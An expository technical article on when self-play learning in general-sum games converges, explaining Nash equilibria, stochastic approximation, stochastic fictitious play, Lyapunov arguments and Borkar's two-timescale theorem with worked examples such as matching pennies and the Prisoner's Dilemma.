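# When self-play learning converges to stable equilibria in general-sum games: stochastic approximation with several timescales

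## Games, self-play and what it means for learning to settle

The theory of learning in games studies how several decision-makers adjust to one another by trial and error, each pursuing its own payoff. Game theorists use it to ask how players could reach an equilibrium that nobody has worked out for them in advance. Machine-learning researchers use it because they often train several systems together, so each system's experience depends on what the others have learned. In both fields, the basic question is whether this mutual adjustment settles, and whether it settles at a solution of the game. Much of what mathematicians can prove about this comes from stochastic approximation, which replaces a long run of small, noisy updates with a smooth differential equation. Updating some quantities much faster than others often splits that equation into simpler ones.

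### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game in its simplest form consists of a finite list of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same moment. Two small games will do for most purposes, with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that matches the concepts of game theory with those of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error). In each cell the row player's payoff comes first. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

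| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and each player draws an action privately. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all cells, with each cell weighted by its probability. Suppose Row cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25. The cells, read left to right and top to bottom, have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375, so Row expects 0.375 + 0 + 0.625 + 0.375 = 1.375 and Column expects 2.625. If the opponent's strategy is held fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities,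 so some single action does at least as well as any mixture.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize. The best replies to any given set of strategies form a convex set (any blend of two best replies is another), and if a sequence of strategies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a set of strategies that is a best reply to itself. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no procedure for players to find it.

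In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Defecting always earns more, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. It is also a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who alone changes strategy does worse (here, earning 0 instead of 1).

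Matching pennies has no equilibrium in single actions, because in every cell one player would gain by switching, and these switches cycle through all four cells. Let q be the probability that Column plays heads. Row's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so Row is indifferent only when q = 1/2. The same reasoning for Column gives p = 1/2, where p is the probability that Row plays heads. In the unique equilibrium, both players therefore choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of zero.

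This equilibrium is not strict. When Column tosses a fair coin, every strategy earns Row zero, so Row's payoff gives no reason to stay at one half. No equilibrium in which a player randomizes is strict, because a player who mixes two actions must earn the same from both. This indifference causes much of the difficulty in learning mixed equilibria.

A game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at the opera, 1 and 2 if they meet at the football, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each person's expected payoff is only 2/3 because they miss each other with probability 5/9. Garrido-Merchán concludes that convergence to a Nash equilibrium does not measure performance,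 which seems right.

### Zero-sum, identical-interest, potential and general-sum games

How hard a game is to learn depends heavily on how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In an identical-interest game, or partnership game, all players receive the same payoff. In a general-sum game the payoffs can relate in any way, so a learning rule that works for general-sum games has to handle both of these cases and all others.

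Potential games are better behaved. A game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of the joint action that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. Every identical-interest game qualifies, with the shared payoff as Φ. The Prisoner's Dilemma also qualifies, with Φ equal to 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when exactly one player defects, and 3 at mutual defection. Switching to defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 against a cooperator and 1 − 0 = 1 against a defector, which matches the changes in Φ.

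Matching pennies has no potential. Each of the four switches around the payoff table raises the switching player's payoff by 2, so Φ would have to be 8 higher on returning to the starting cell.

A potential Φ rises whenever a player gains by switching actions alone. If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they can never return to an earlier cell. There are finitely many cells, so the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. That equilibrium may leave every player worse off than at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Φ rises from 0 to 3 as the players move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, while each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

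### Why self-play is harder than learning alone

In self-play all players in a game learn at once, each using the same kind of learning rule. (Some machine-learning researchers keep the word for a single strategy that trains against copies of itself, which is a special case.)

A player whose opponents never change faces an ordinary one-person problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row chooses between payoffs of 3 and 5 if Column always cooperates, and between 0 and 1 if Column always defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so it hardly matters whether Column's strategy is really fixed. It matters a great deal in matching pennies, where Row's best reply is always heads if Column plays heads slightly more than half the time, and always tails if slightly less. A small drift in one player's strategy can therefore reverse the other's best reply, and as the other player adjusts, the first starts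 to drift back. This is why Garrido-Merchán accepts the common practice of treating other learners as part of the environment only where those learners' strategies are not changing.

A lone learner also has a measure of progress. If its updates follow the slope of its expected payoff, the payoff rises, and because it has an upper limit, it must eventually level off. With several learners, each follows the slope of its own expected payoff, but the others' updates keep changing how that payoff depends on its strategy. In a potential game, Φ can still serve as a common measure of progress. In general, there is no single quantity that all the players are improving, so a convergence proof needs a different argument.

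*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a catalog of design choices for multi-agent reinforcement learning, notes that a player's target moves more slowly the less its payoff depends on what others do. In a stochastic game, even a player whose payoff depends only on its own actions and the current state can still face a moving target, because joint actions also influence which state comes next. One remedy in the catalog is to have the players learn at different speeds. A fast learner can then treat a slow one as nearly fixed and settle on a good reply, while the slow learner faces an opponent that has, in effect, already replied.

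### Rest points, attractors and cycles

To define "settling" precisely, suppose that learning follows a differential equation. The list of all players' current strategies is a position, and the equation assigns a velocity to every position. Learning then moves like a leaf on a pond with steady currents, where the current under the leaf determines where it goes next.

A rest point is a state where the dynamics stop, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. It is stable if trajectories that start close enough stay as close as one likes forever, though they may circle it without getting nearer. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. A rest point is unstable if some trajectories move at least some fixed distance away, however close to it they are required to start.

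An attractor extends the idea of asymptotic stability from a point to a set. It is a compact (closed and bounded) invariant set, meaning that a path through any point in it stays in it both forward and backward in time. It also attracts all paths that start in some surrounding neighborhood, and does so uniformly, meaning that for any chosen distance, there is a single time after which all these paths are within that distance of the set. The simplest attractor is an asymptotically stable rest point. A limit cycle is a closed loop with no other closed loops right beside it, so neighboring paths spiral toward it or away from it. If they spiral toward it from both sides, the loop is an attractor, and learning that falls into it keeps cycling forever.

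In a linear equation, velocity equals a fixed matrix times the displacement from the rest point, and the eigenvalues of the matrix determine whether the rest point is stable. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero displacement v has velocity λv, so a path that starts at v is at e^(λt)v after time t. The real part of λ sets the rate of growth or decay, and an imaginary part adds rotation. The rest point is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive real part.

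Matching pennies provides a two-variable example. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 for the players' distances from the equilibrium. Row's expected payoff works out to 4xy and Column's to −4xy. Let each player move along the slope of their own payoff, and add an extra term of strength d that pulls toward the fair coin when d is negative and pushes away when it is positive:

dx/dt = d·x + 4y

dy/dt = −4x + d·y

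The eigenvalues solve (d − λ)² + 16 = 0, so λ = d ± 4i. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2d(x² + y²), so the distance is multiplied by e^(dt) over time t, as the real part of the eigenvalues implies. The path completes a turn about every 1.57 units of time.

With d = −1, the players spiral inward, and a pair that starts at distance 0.4 from the equilibrium is at distance 0.02 after three time units. With d = 1, they spiral outward until a probability reaches 0 or 1. With d = 0, which is plain payoff-following, they move in a circle around the equilibrium. The equilibrium is then stable but not asymptotically stable, and the circle is not a limit cycle, because players who start slightly farther out follow a slightly larger circle.

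Most learning equations are nonlinear. Near a rest point, they can be replaced with their best linear approximation, whose matrix, called the game Jacobian, contains the derivatives of all players' update directions. The eigenvalue test carries over when every real part is negative or at least one is positive. When the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation doesn't determine stability, because the terms it omits may push the path toward the rest point or away from it. Plain payoff-following in matching pennies is such a case, which is one reason small changes to a learning rule can completely change its behavior in that game.

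### What "converges" can mean

Convergence in learning can mean either that the strategies themselves approach a fixed limit, called last-iterate convergence, or that their time average since the start of play approaches a limit. Neither kind of convergence by itself guarantees that the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

The circle in matching pennies shows that the time average of the strategies can converge even when the strategies themselves do not. On a circle of radius 0.4, each player's probability of heads swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, but the swings cancel in the average. If x starts at its peak, its average after time T differs from zero by at most 0.4/(4T), which is 0.01 at T = 10, so the time average converges to the equilibrium. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) contains the same contrast for two other learning rules in this game. Under both, the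 strategies cycle while their averages approach the fair coin. The proof uses the fact that in a two-player game each player's payoff is linear in the one opponent's strategy, so it does not extend as it stands to three players.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium if both use no-regret rules, meaning rules whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight vanishes over time. However, *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) shows that for a broad class of these rules, the strategies themselves keep oscillating when players see only each other's actions and not the probabilities behind them. The averaging result therefore gives no guarantee to anyone who plans to use the final strategies instead of the average.

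Outside zero-sum games, even the time average of play can fail to converge. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. When play follows a stable cycle through four action pairs, the time average converges to a Nash equilibrium. According to the review of earlier results in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Krishna and Sjöström proved that the average does not converge when play repeats a cycle of more than four action pairs in a two-player game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability.

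Strategies can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Consider a rule that increases or decreases the probability of an action in proportion to how often the player already uses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with p and q now the probabilities of cooperating, one such rule is dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(1 + q), and likewise for q. Two players who cooperate with certainty never change their strategies, because neither ever tries defecting. But mutual cooperation is unstable by the eigenvalue test, since both eigenvalues there equal 2 and any small chance of defection grows. Mutual defection is stable, with both eigenvalues equal to −1.

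An average can also mislead by hiding how the players' actions are correlated. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players of rock-paper-scissors always choose the same action as each other, and play each of the three a third of the time. Each player's frequencies match the Nash equilibrium, yet a player about to choose rock would gain by choosing paper, since the opponent is also about to choose rock. This joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could do better by committing to one fixed action throughout. In any finite game, the record of joint play under no-regret learning approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is a weaker result than approaching Nash equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a counterpart for stochastic games. Under two standard kinds of algorithm, the long-run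 record of states and strategies approaches a set of relaxed equilibria, whether or not the strategies settle.

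## How a noisy learning rule becomes a differential equation

The stability tests above apply to learning that follows a differential equation exactly. Most learners instead play a round, see one random outcome and make a small correction, so their updates follow the equation only on average. Stochastic approximation gives conditions under which these updates still end up where the equation would take them.

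### The update and the size of its steps

The theory covers rules of the form

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ [F(xₙ) + Mₙ₊₁]

Here xₙ is the list of learned quantities after n rounds (in a game, usually every player's strategy), αₙ is the step size, and F(xₙ) is the average direction of the update at xₙ. Mₙ₊₁ is noise whose expected value is zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A running average is the simplest case. If S is the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and Z is 1 if the next toss is heads and 0 if it is tails, the new share is S + (Z − S)/(n + 1). The step size is 1/(n + 1), the average direction is 1/2 − S, and the noise is Z − 1/2.

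Robbins and Monro introduced the method in 1951 to find the root of a function that they could measure only with error. The standard conditions on the step sizes carry their names:

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The infinite sum of step sizes lets the learner travel any distance. If αₙ = 1/n², the steps add up to about 1.64, so a learner whose average direction never exceeds length 1 cannot be relied on to reach a target at distance 2. The finite sum of squares controls the noise. If the noise in each round has variance at most K, the noise added from round n onward has total variance at most K(αₙ² + αₙ₊₁² + …), which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a constant step size, every round adds as much noise as the last, so the learner keeps fluctuating around its target indefinitely. Step sizes of 1/n^ξ satisfy both conditions when 1/2 < ξ ≤ 1.

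The power 2 comes from the assumption that the noise has finite variance. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the 2 with a general p above 1. If the p-th moment of the noise is finite, steps proportional to 1/n^ξ give convergence with probability 1 whenever 1/p < ξ ≤ 1. For ξ at or below 1/p, they constructed noise that prevents convergence. Noise with infinite variance therefore requires smaller steps. Randomly drawn actions in a finite game produce bounded noise, which allows any ξ between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that F pulls the iterates toward a single point from everywhere. Many games do not satisfy this assumption, so the usual results for games keep the condition on squares.

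Three further assumptions are standard, and recent papers such as *Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement* (2026) still list them in much the same form. F must be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, moving the position by a distance d changes F by at most L·d. The variance of the noise must grow no faster than the square of the distance from the origin. The iterates must also stay bounded, which strategies do automatically because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

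For other learned quantities, boundedness needs a proof. *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) includes a common test based on how F behaves far from the origin. Let F∞(x) be the limit of F(rx)/r as r grows. If every solution of dx/dt = F∞(x) converges to the origin, and solutions that start near the origin stay near it, the iterates stay bounded with probability 1.

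The noise need not average to zero in every round, either. When a game has states, the current state influences the next one, so errors in successive rounds are correlated. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates a theorem by Liu and colleagues for noise from a finite Markov chain in which every state can eventually lead to every other. By this theorem, the iterates converge to the rest point of the averaged ODE if that point is globally asymptotically stable, the steps are proportional to 1/(n + c) for a constant c, and the update meets some regularity conditions.

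### From separate steps to a continuous path

To compare the iterates with a differential equation, we place xₙ at time tₙ = α₀ + α₁ + … + αₙ₋₁ and join successive points with straight lines to form a path X(t). The average step from xₙ is αₙF(xₙ) and takes time αₙ, so the path's average velocity there is F(xₙ). With step sizes of 1/n, tₙ is roughly the natural logarithm of the round number, so each unit of time takes about 2.7 times as many rounds as the one before. Rounds 1,000 to 20,000 span about three units.

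For a fixed length of time T, we compare X from time t to t + T with the solution of the limit ODE, dx/dt = F(x), that starts at X(t). The two differ partly because of noise, which adds up over this stretch to a sum of terms αₖMₖ₊₁. If the stretch begins at round n, the variance of this sum is at most K times the sum of the squared step sizes from round n onward. With step sizes of 1/n, this bound is about K/n. For K = 1 and n = 10,000, the accumulated noise is typically 0.01 or less, even though later stretches contain more rounds. Doob's inequality gives a bound of the same order for the largest value the accumulated noise reaches during the stretch. By the martingale convergence theorem, the full series of noise terms converges with probability 1, so the noise accumulated over a stretch vanishes as t grows.

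The path also differs from the ODE because the learner holds its direction fixed during each step, while the ODE's direction changes continuously. This error is of order αₖ² per step, so it also vanishes over late stretches.

Small errors can grow, because the ODE may carry nearby points apart. But the Lipschitz condition limits the growth over time T to a factor of e^(LT), by Grönwall's inequality. That factor stays the same as t increases, while the errors it multiplies go to zero. Writing Φₕ(x) for the point that the ODE reaches from x after time h, it follows that for every T

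max over 0 ≤ h ≤ T of |X(t + h) − Φₕ(X(t))| → 0 as t → ∞

A path with this property is called an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, a notion from Benaïm and Hirsch. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) gives the standard account.

The comparison restarts from the learner's current position at every t, so X need not stay close to any single solution of the ODE forever. For example, when players in matching pennies follow the slopes of their payoffs, the ODE moves them around circles. Small errors can shift X from one circle to another, and nothing brings it back.

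Many learners in practice use a constant step size b, which requires a different argument. Bournez and Cohen (2018), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, studied rules in which one randomly selected player updates in each round. A stretch of time T contains T/b rounds, each adding variance of order b², so the total variance is of order T·b and vanishes as b goes to zero. They proved that in this limit the path converges in distribution to the solution of an ODE. Each player's velocity in that ODE is proportional to the probability of selecting that player, so a player who updates twice as often learns twice as fast. The result does not cover running more and more rounds with b fixed. In that case the noise persists, and over a long enough run it may carry the players out of a region that the ODE would never leave.

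### Where the path can end up

The limit set of X consists of the points that X comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Learning converges exactly when this set is a single point. To describe which limit sets are possible, Benaïm used an idea from dynamical systems that allows for small errors. A compact invariant set L is internally chain transitive if, for every T > 0 and ε > 0, it is possible to get from any point of L to any other by alternately following the ODE inside L for at least time T and jumping by less than ε, with finitely many jumps. Equivalently, the ODE restricted to L has no attractor other than L itself.

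If the iterates stay bounded, their limit set is internally chain transitive with probability 1. This is Benaïm's limit-set theorem, as stated in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010). The limit set can be a rest point, but it can also be a closed loop.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* illustrates the definition with two flows on a circle. In the first, everything moves clockwise except at two rest points, a and b. Every path of this ODE ends at a or b, yet the whole circle is internally chain transitive, because an arbitrarily small jump is enough to get past a rest point. Learning could therefore circulate forever without contradicting the theorem, so checking that every path of the ODE ends at a rest point is not enough to prove that learning converges. In the second flow, both arcs lead from a to b. The circle now contains a smaller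 attractor, b, so the whole circle cannot be a limit set, and the only possible limits are a and b.

The theorem can sometimes exclude very little. In matching pennies, each circle around the equilibrium is internally chain transitive, and so is the whole disk the circles fill, because tiny jumps lead gradually from one circle to the next.

Much stronger conclusions are possible when the ODE has an attractor. The basin of attraction of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the ODE converges to it, and the attractor is global if its basin is the whole space. An internally chain transitive set cannot contain a smaller attractor, so it must lie inside a global one. So if the ODE has a globally attracting rest point, the iterates converge to it with probability 1. In most convergence proofs for learning in games, the goal is to show that the ODE has such a point.

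If an attractor is only local, the iterates converge to it with positive probability, provided they can reach its basin. *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) requires the basin to contain an attainable point, meaning one that the process still has a positive probability of coming arbitrarily close to after any given round, however late. If the process enters the basin late enough, the remaining noise will more likely than not be too small to push it out. The probability of convergence to this attractor is usually below 1, because the process may settle at another one instead.

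A lemma that Kushner and Clark published in 1978 replaces this probability with a condition on the individual run. Let x* be an asymptotically stable rest point, and let C be a compact subset of its basin. If the iterates stay bounded, the noise over late stretches vanishes as above, and the iterates return to C infinitely often, then they converge to x*. Because C is compact, the ODE brings every point of C close to x* within some fixed time T. After a late enough visit to C, the learner follows the ODE closely for time T and so also ends up near x*. From then on, the errors are too small to move it away. The iterates must return to C, and not just to the basin, because a path that starts near the basin's edge may take arbitrarily long to approach x*.

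The Kushner–Clark lemma does not establish how likely the iterates are to keep returning to C, and working this out is often the hard part of applying it. A variant covers rules that project each update back into a permitted region, and *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* also uses it. The projection is useful in games because a raw update can produce negative probabilities.

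None of this rules out convergence to an unstable rest point. Such a point is also an internally chain transitive set, and a learner without noise that starts exactly there stays there. Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved that sufficiently varied noise prevents such convergence with probability one. In the version that Leslie and Collins use, the rest point p must be linearly unstable, meaning that the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue with positive real part. The derivatives must be continuous, and the step sizes must stay between two constant multiples of 1/n^ρ for some ρ above 1/2 and up to 1. Near p, the noise must be bounded, and its expected push in every direction must be at least some fixed positive amount. Under these conditions, the probability that the iterates converge to p is zero.

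The reason is clearest in one dimension with step sizes of 1/n. The noise remaining after round n has a total variance of order 1/n, so with at least some fixed probability it moves the iterate a distance of order 1/√n away from p. Because the average direction points away from p, the iterate then has at least some fixed probability of never returning. The probability of permanent escape therefore stays above a fixed level after every round. This rules out convergence to p with positive probability, because in runs that converged, the probability of convergence given what has happened so far would have to approach 1.

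The survey's example is an urn of red and black balls. In each round, someone draws three balls with replacement and adds one ball of the majority color among the three. If the share of red is x, the next ball added is red with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the average direction is 3x² − 2x³ − x = −x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). The share of red tends to fall when it is below one half and rise when it is above. The rest point at one half is unstable, and the urn ends up almost entirely red or almost entirely black.

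The condition on noise can fail in games. Leslie and Collins note that this can happen with a rule by Börgers and Sarin, in which each reward directly changes the probability of the action that produced it. All the randomness comes from the players' strategies, so it disappears as each player comes close to always choosing one action. Learning can then converge to a combination of actions that is not an equilibrium.

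### Stochastic fictitious play

*A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2024) fits a wide range of learning rules into this scheme, including gradient methods, exponential weights and rules for players who see only their own payoffs. Stochastic fictitious play is one of the simplest to work through in full.

In ordinary fictitious play, the best response to past frequencies jumps when one action overtakes another as the best, so F is not Lipschitz, and the best response is not unique when actions tie. Benaïm and coauthors extended the limit-set theorem to equations that allow a set of velocities at a point, as *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) recounts. *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics* (2026) gives a version for systems that mix continuous motion with jumps. The alternative to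 extending the theorem is to smooth the best response.

A smooth best response is the strategy πᵢ that maximizes

rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + τvᵢ(πᵢ)

where rᵢ is player i's expected payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and τ > 0 is the temperature. The function vᵢ rewards randomizing. It is smooth and strictly concave, and its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so there is exactly one maximizer, and it gives every action positive probability. Write βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) for this maximizer. If vᵢ is the entropy −Σ πᵢ(a) ln πᵢ(a), the result is the logit response, which plays each action a with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)/τ). A high temperature makes all actions almost equally likely, and a low one concentrates nearly all the probability on the best.

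A Nash distribution is a set of strategies that are smooth best responses to one another. It is generally not a Nash equilibrium, but with logit responses no player can gain more than τ ln m by deviating from it, where m is the number of that player's actions. This is because a logit response maximizes the sum of the payoff and an entropy term. The entropy term is zero for a single action and at most τ ln m for any strategy, so no single action's payoff can exceed the logit response's by more than τ ln m.

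In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating if the other player cooperates with probability q. At the Nash distribution, each player therefore cooperates with probability p, where p = 1/(1 + exp((1 + p)/τ)). At temperature τ = 0.5 each player cooperates about 10 percent of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about once in 22,000 rounds.

In stochastic fictitious play, each player draws an action from the smooth best response to the others' past frequencies. Let σₙ be the list of all players' frequencies after n rounds, and let e be the list of actions in the next round, with a 1 for each action played and a 0 for each of the rest. Then

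σₙ₊₁ = (nσₙ + e)/(n + 1) = σₙ + (e − σₙ)/(n + 1)

The expected value of e is β(σₙ), because that is the distribution from which the players draw. Writing e as β(σₙ) plus noise puts the update in the required form, with step size 1/(n + 1) and F(σ) = β(σ) − σ. The limit ODE is therefore

dσ/dt = β(σ) − σ

or in words, the rate of change is the smooth best response minus the current strategy. Its rest points are exactly the Nash distributions. The strategy in this equation is the record of past play, not the distribution from which a player draws the next action. But β is continuous, so if the frequencies converge to a Nash distribution, the strategies that the players actually use converge to it as well. Ordinary fictitious play offers no such guarantee in matching pennies, where the frequencies converge but the players never stop switching between heads and tails.

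In matching pennies, let x and y again be the distances of Row's and Column's probabilities of heads from one half. Heads earns Row 2y and tails earns −2y, so the logit response depends on the difference, 4y:

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−4y/τ)) − 1/2 − x

dy/dt = 1/(1 + exp(4x/τ)) − 1/2 − y

By symmetry, the Nash distribution is the fair coin for both players at every temperature. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) has slope 1/4 at zero, so near the fair coin the equations become

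dx/dt = −x + y/τ

dy/dt = −x/τ − y

The eigenvalues solve (−1 − λ)² + 1/τ² = 0, so λ = −1 ± i/τ. Their real part is −1 at every temperature, so play spirals inward, and a lower temperature only makes it turn faster. At temperature 0.5, a full turn takes about 3.1 units of time, during which the number of rounds grows about 23-fold. At temperature 0.1, a full turn takes 0.63 units, and the number of rounds slightly less than doubles. Smoothing turns the endless circles of plain payoff-following into a spiral because the term −σ in the ODE pulls both players back from their current position.

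In the ODE, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, which corresponds to shrinking in proportion to 1/n over n rounds. Noise makes the actual frequencies converge more slowly. For the linearized update, the expected squared distance is eventually about 1/(2n), so each frequency is typically about 1/(2√n) from one half. After 10,000 rounds that is 0.005, the same as for a player who tosses a fair coin each round and learns nothing. The ODE method alone does not give such rates. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives rates that hold with probability 1 for updates that contract toward their target.

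### Lyapunov functions for zero-sum and partnership games

Eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near a rest point. To prove convergence from every starting point, mathematicians look for a Lyapunov function, a continuous function that falls along every path of the ODE except at rest points. Small errors could still raise the function's value by moving learning through a continuous range of rest points, so the set of values at rest points must contain no interval. Under this condition, every possible limit set consists of rest points at which the function has the same value. If there are also only countably many rest points, learning converges to one of them.

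Leslie and Collins credit Hofbauer and Hopkins with Lyapunov functions for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player partnership games. In the zero-sum case, a function that works is the total amount that the two players could gain, in smoothed payoff, by switching to their smooth best responses. Let r(π₁, π₂) be Row's payoff, so that Column's is −r(π₁, π₂), and let b₁ and b₂ be the smooth best responses to π₂ and π₁. When the two gains are added, the players' current payoffs cancel, which leaves

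V = r(b₁, π₂) + τv₁(b₁) − τv₁(π₁) − r(π₁, b₂) + τv₂(b₂) − τv₂(π₂)

V is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash distribution. To find how fast it changes, let π₁ move with velocity b₁ − π₁ and π₂ with velocity b₂ − π₂. The responses b₁ and b₂ move too, but since each of them already maximizes its player's smoothed payoff, their movement has no first-order effect. The remaining change in the two payoff terms is

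r(b₁, b₂ − π₂) − r(b₁ − π₁, b₂) = r(π₁, b₂) − r(b₁, π₂)

because r is linear in each strategy and the terms r(b₁, b₂) cancel. Since v₁ is concave, v₁(π₁) rises at a rate of at least v₁(b₁) − v₁(π₁), and the same holds for v₂. Adding everything up gives

dV/dt ≤ −V

So V falls at least as fast as e^(−t). In matching pennies at temperature 0.5, if Row has played heads 90 percent of the time and Column has played heads half the time, V is about 0.66. Three units of time later, it is at most 0.033. V is strictly convex, so it can be zero at only one point. Every two-player zero-sum game therefore has exactly one Nash distribution at each temperature, and stochastic fictitious play converges to it with probability 1.

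In a general-sum game, the players' total possible gain is still well defined, but the terms that cancel here may not cancel, so the total can rise.

For partnership games, with r now the shared payoff, the function is

U = r(π) + τ Σ vᵢ(πᵢ)

U rises along paths of the ODE, so −U is the Lyapunov function. As a function of one player's strategy, U is strictly concave and highest at that player's smooth best response, so moving straight toward that response raises U unless the player is already there. Under the ODE, every player moves this way at once, and the rate of change of U at any instant is the sum of the players' contributions. Leslie and Collins point out that the argument works for any number of players.

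It also covers potential games, which *Multiple-timescales learning in games* (Leslie, 2025) lists among those in which stochastic fictitious play converges. A smooth best response depends only on the differences between the payoffs of a player's own actions, and in a potential game these equal the differences in the potential Φ. The players therefore respond exactly as they would if they all received Φ as their payoff.

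A partnership game, unlike a zero-sum game, can have several Nash distributions. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise. At the Nash distribution where each player chooses both actions with equal probability, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1/(2τ). At temperature τ = 0.25 they are 1 and −3, so this Nash distribution is unstable. The other two Nash distributions are stable, and in each of them both players favor the same action, which each chooses about 98 percent of the time. U is about 0.85 at the unstable point and 1.01 at the stable ones.

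In this small game, learning must converge to one of the three Nash distributions because of U. Both players keep randomizing near the unstable point, so the noise acts in every direction there, and by Pemantle's theorem learning converges to that point with probability zero. Every action always has positive probability, so both stable points can always be reached, and learning converges to each with positive probability. Which one the players reach depends on chance, mostly in the early rounds, when the steps are large.

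Stochastic fictitious play requires each player to know their own payoffs and observe the others' actions. Leslie and Collins showed that players who observe only their own rewards can follow the same ODE if they estimate the value of each action on a faster timescale than they change their strategies. Their learning can therefore also fail to converge in the games where stochastic fictitious play fails. For example, in Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash distribution is linearly unstable for some temperatures and smoothing functions, and learning then almost surely does not converge to it.

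## Several learning speeds at once: separating fast and slow quantities

Players who see only their own rewards cannot compute a smooth best response directly. They have to learn what each action is worth and how often to play it at the same time. The worth of an action depends on what the other players do, so it changes whenever their strategies change. If the strategies change slowly enough, the estimates can track these changes, and learning proceeds almost as if the estimates were always exact. Borkar turned this idea into a theorem in 1997, and most later work on learning at several speeds builds on it.

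### Borkar's two-timescale theorem

The theorem concerns two coupled updates, a fast one for x and a slow one for y, each of which may be a list of numbers:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ [h(xₙ, yₙ) + Mₙ₊₁]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ [g(xₙ, yₙ) + M′ₙ₊₁]

As Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates it, the theorem has these conditions:

- The functions h and g are Lipschitz.
- Given the past, the noise has expected value zero and a variance of at most a constant times 1 + |xₙ|² + |yₙ|².
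- Both step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and bₙ/aₙ → 0.
- The iterates stay bounded with probability 1.
- For every fixed y, the fast equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has a unique globally asymptotically stable rest point s(y), and s is a Lipschitz function of y.
- The slow equation dy/dt = g(s(y), y) has a unique globally asymptotically stable rest point y*.

Under these conditions, xₙ converges to s(y*) and yₙ to y* with probability 1. Leslie and Collins use a version without the last condition, in which xₙ − s(yₙ) still goes to zero and the path of y is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the slow equation. The earlier results on limit sets and attractors then apply to the slow equation alone. This version is more useful for games, where the slow equation often has several rest points.

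The ratio of the slow step size to the fast one must go to zero, so a slow step that is always a tenth of the fast one does not qualify. A common choice is aₙ = n^−0.6 for the fast step and bₙ = 1/n for the slow one, whose ratio is n^−0.4. A million updates then cover about 626 units of ODE time on the fast timescale and about 14 on the slow one. The separation grows as learning goes on. A unit of slow time that starts at update 1,000 contains roughly 20 units of fast time, while the last unit before update 1,000,000 contains about 207.

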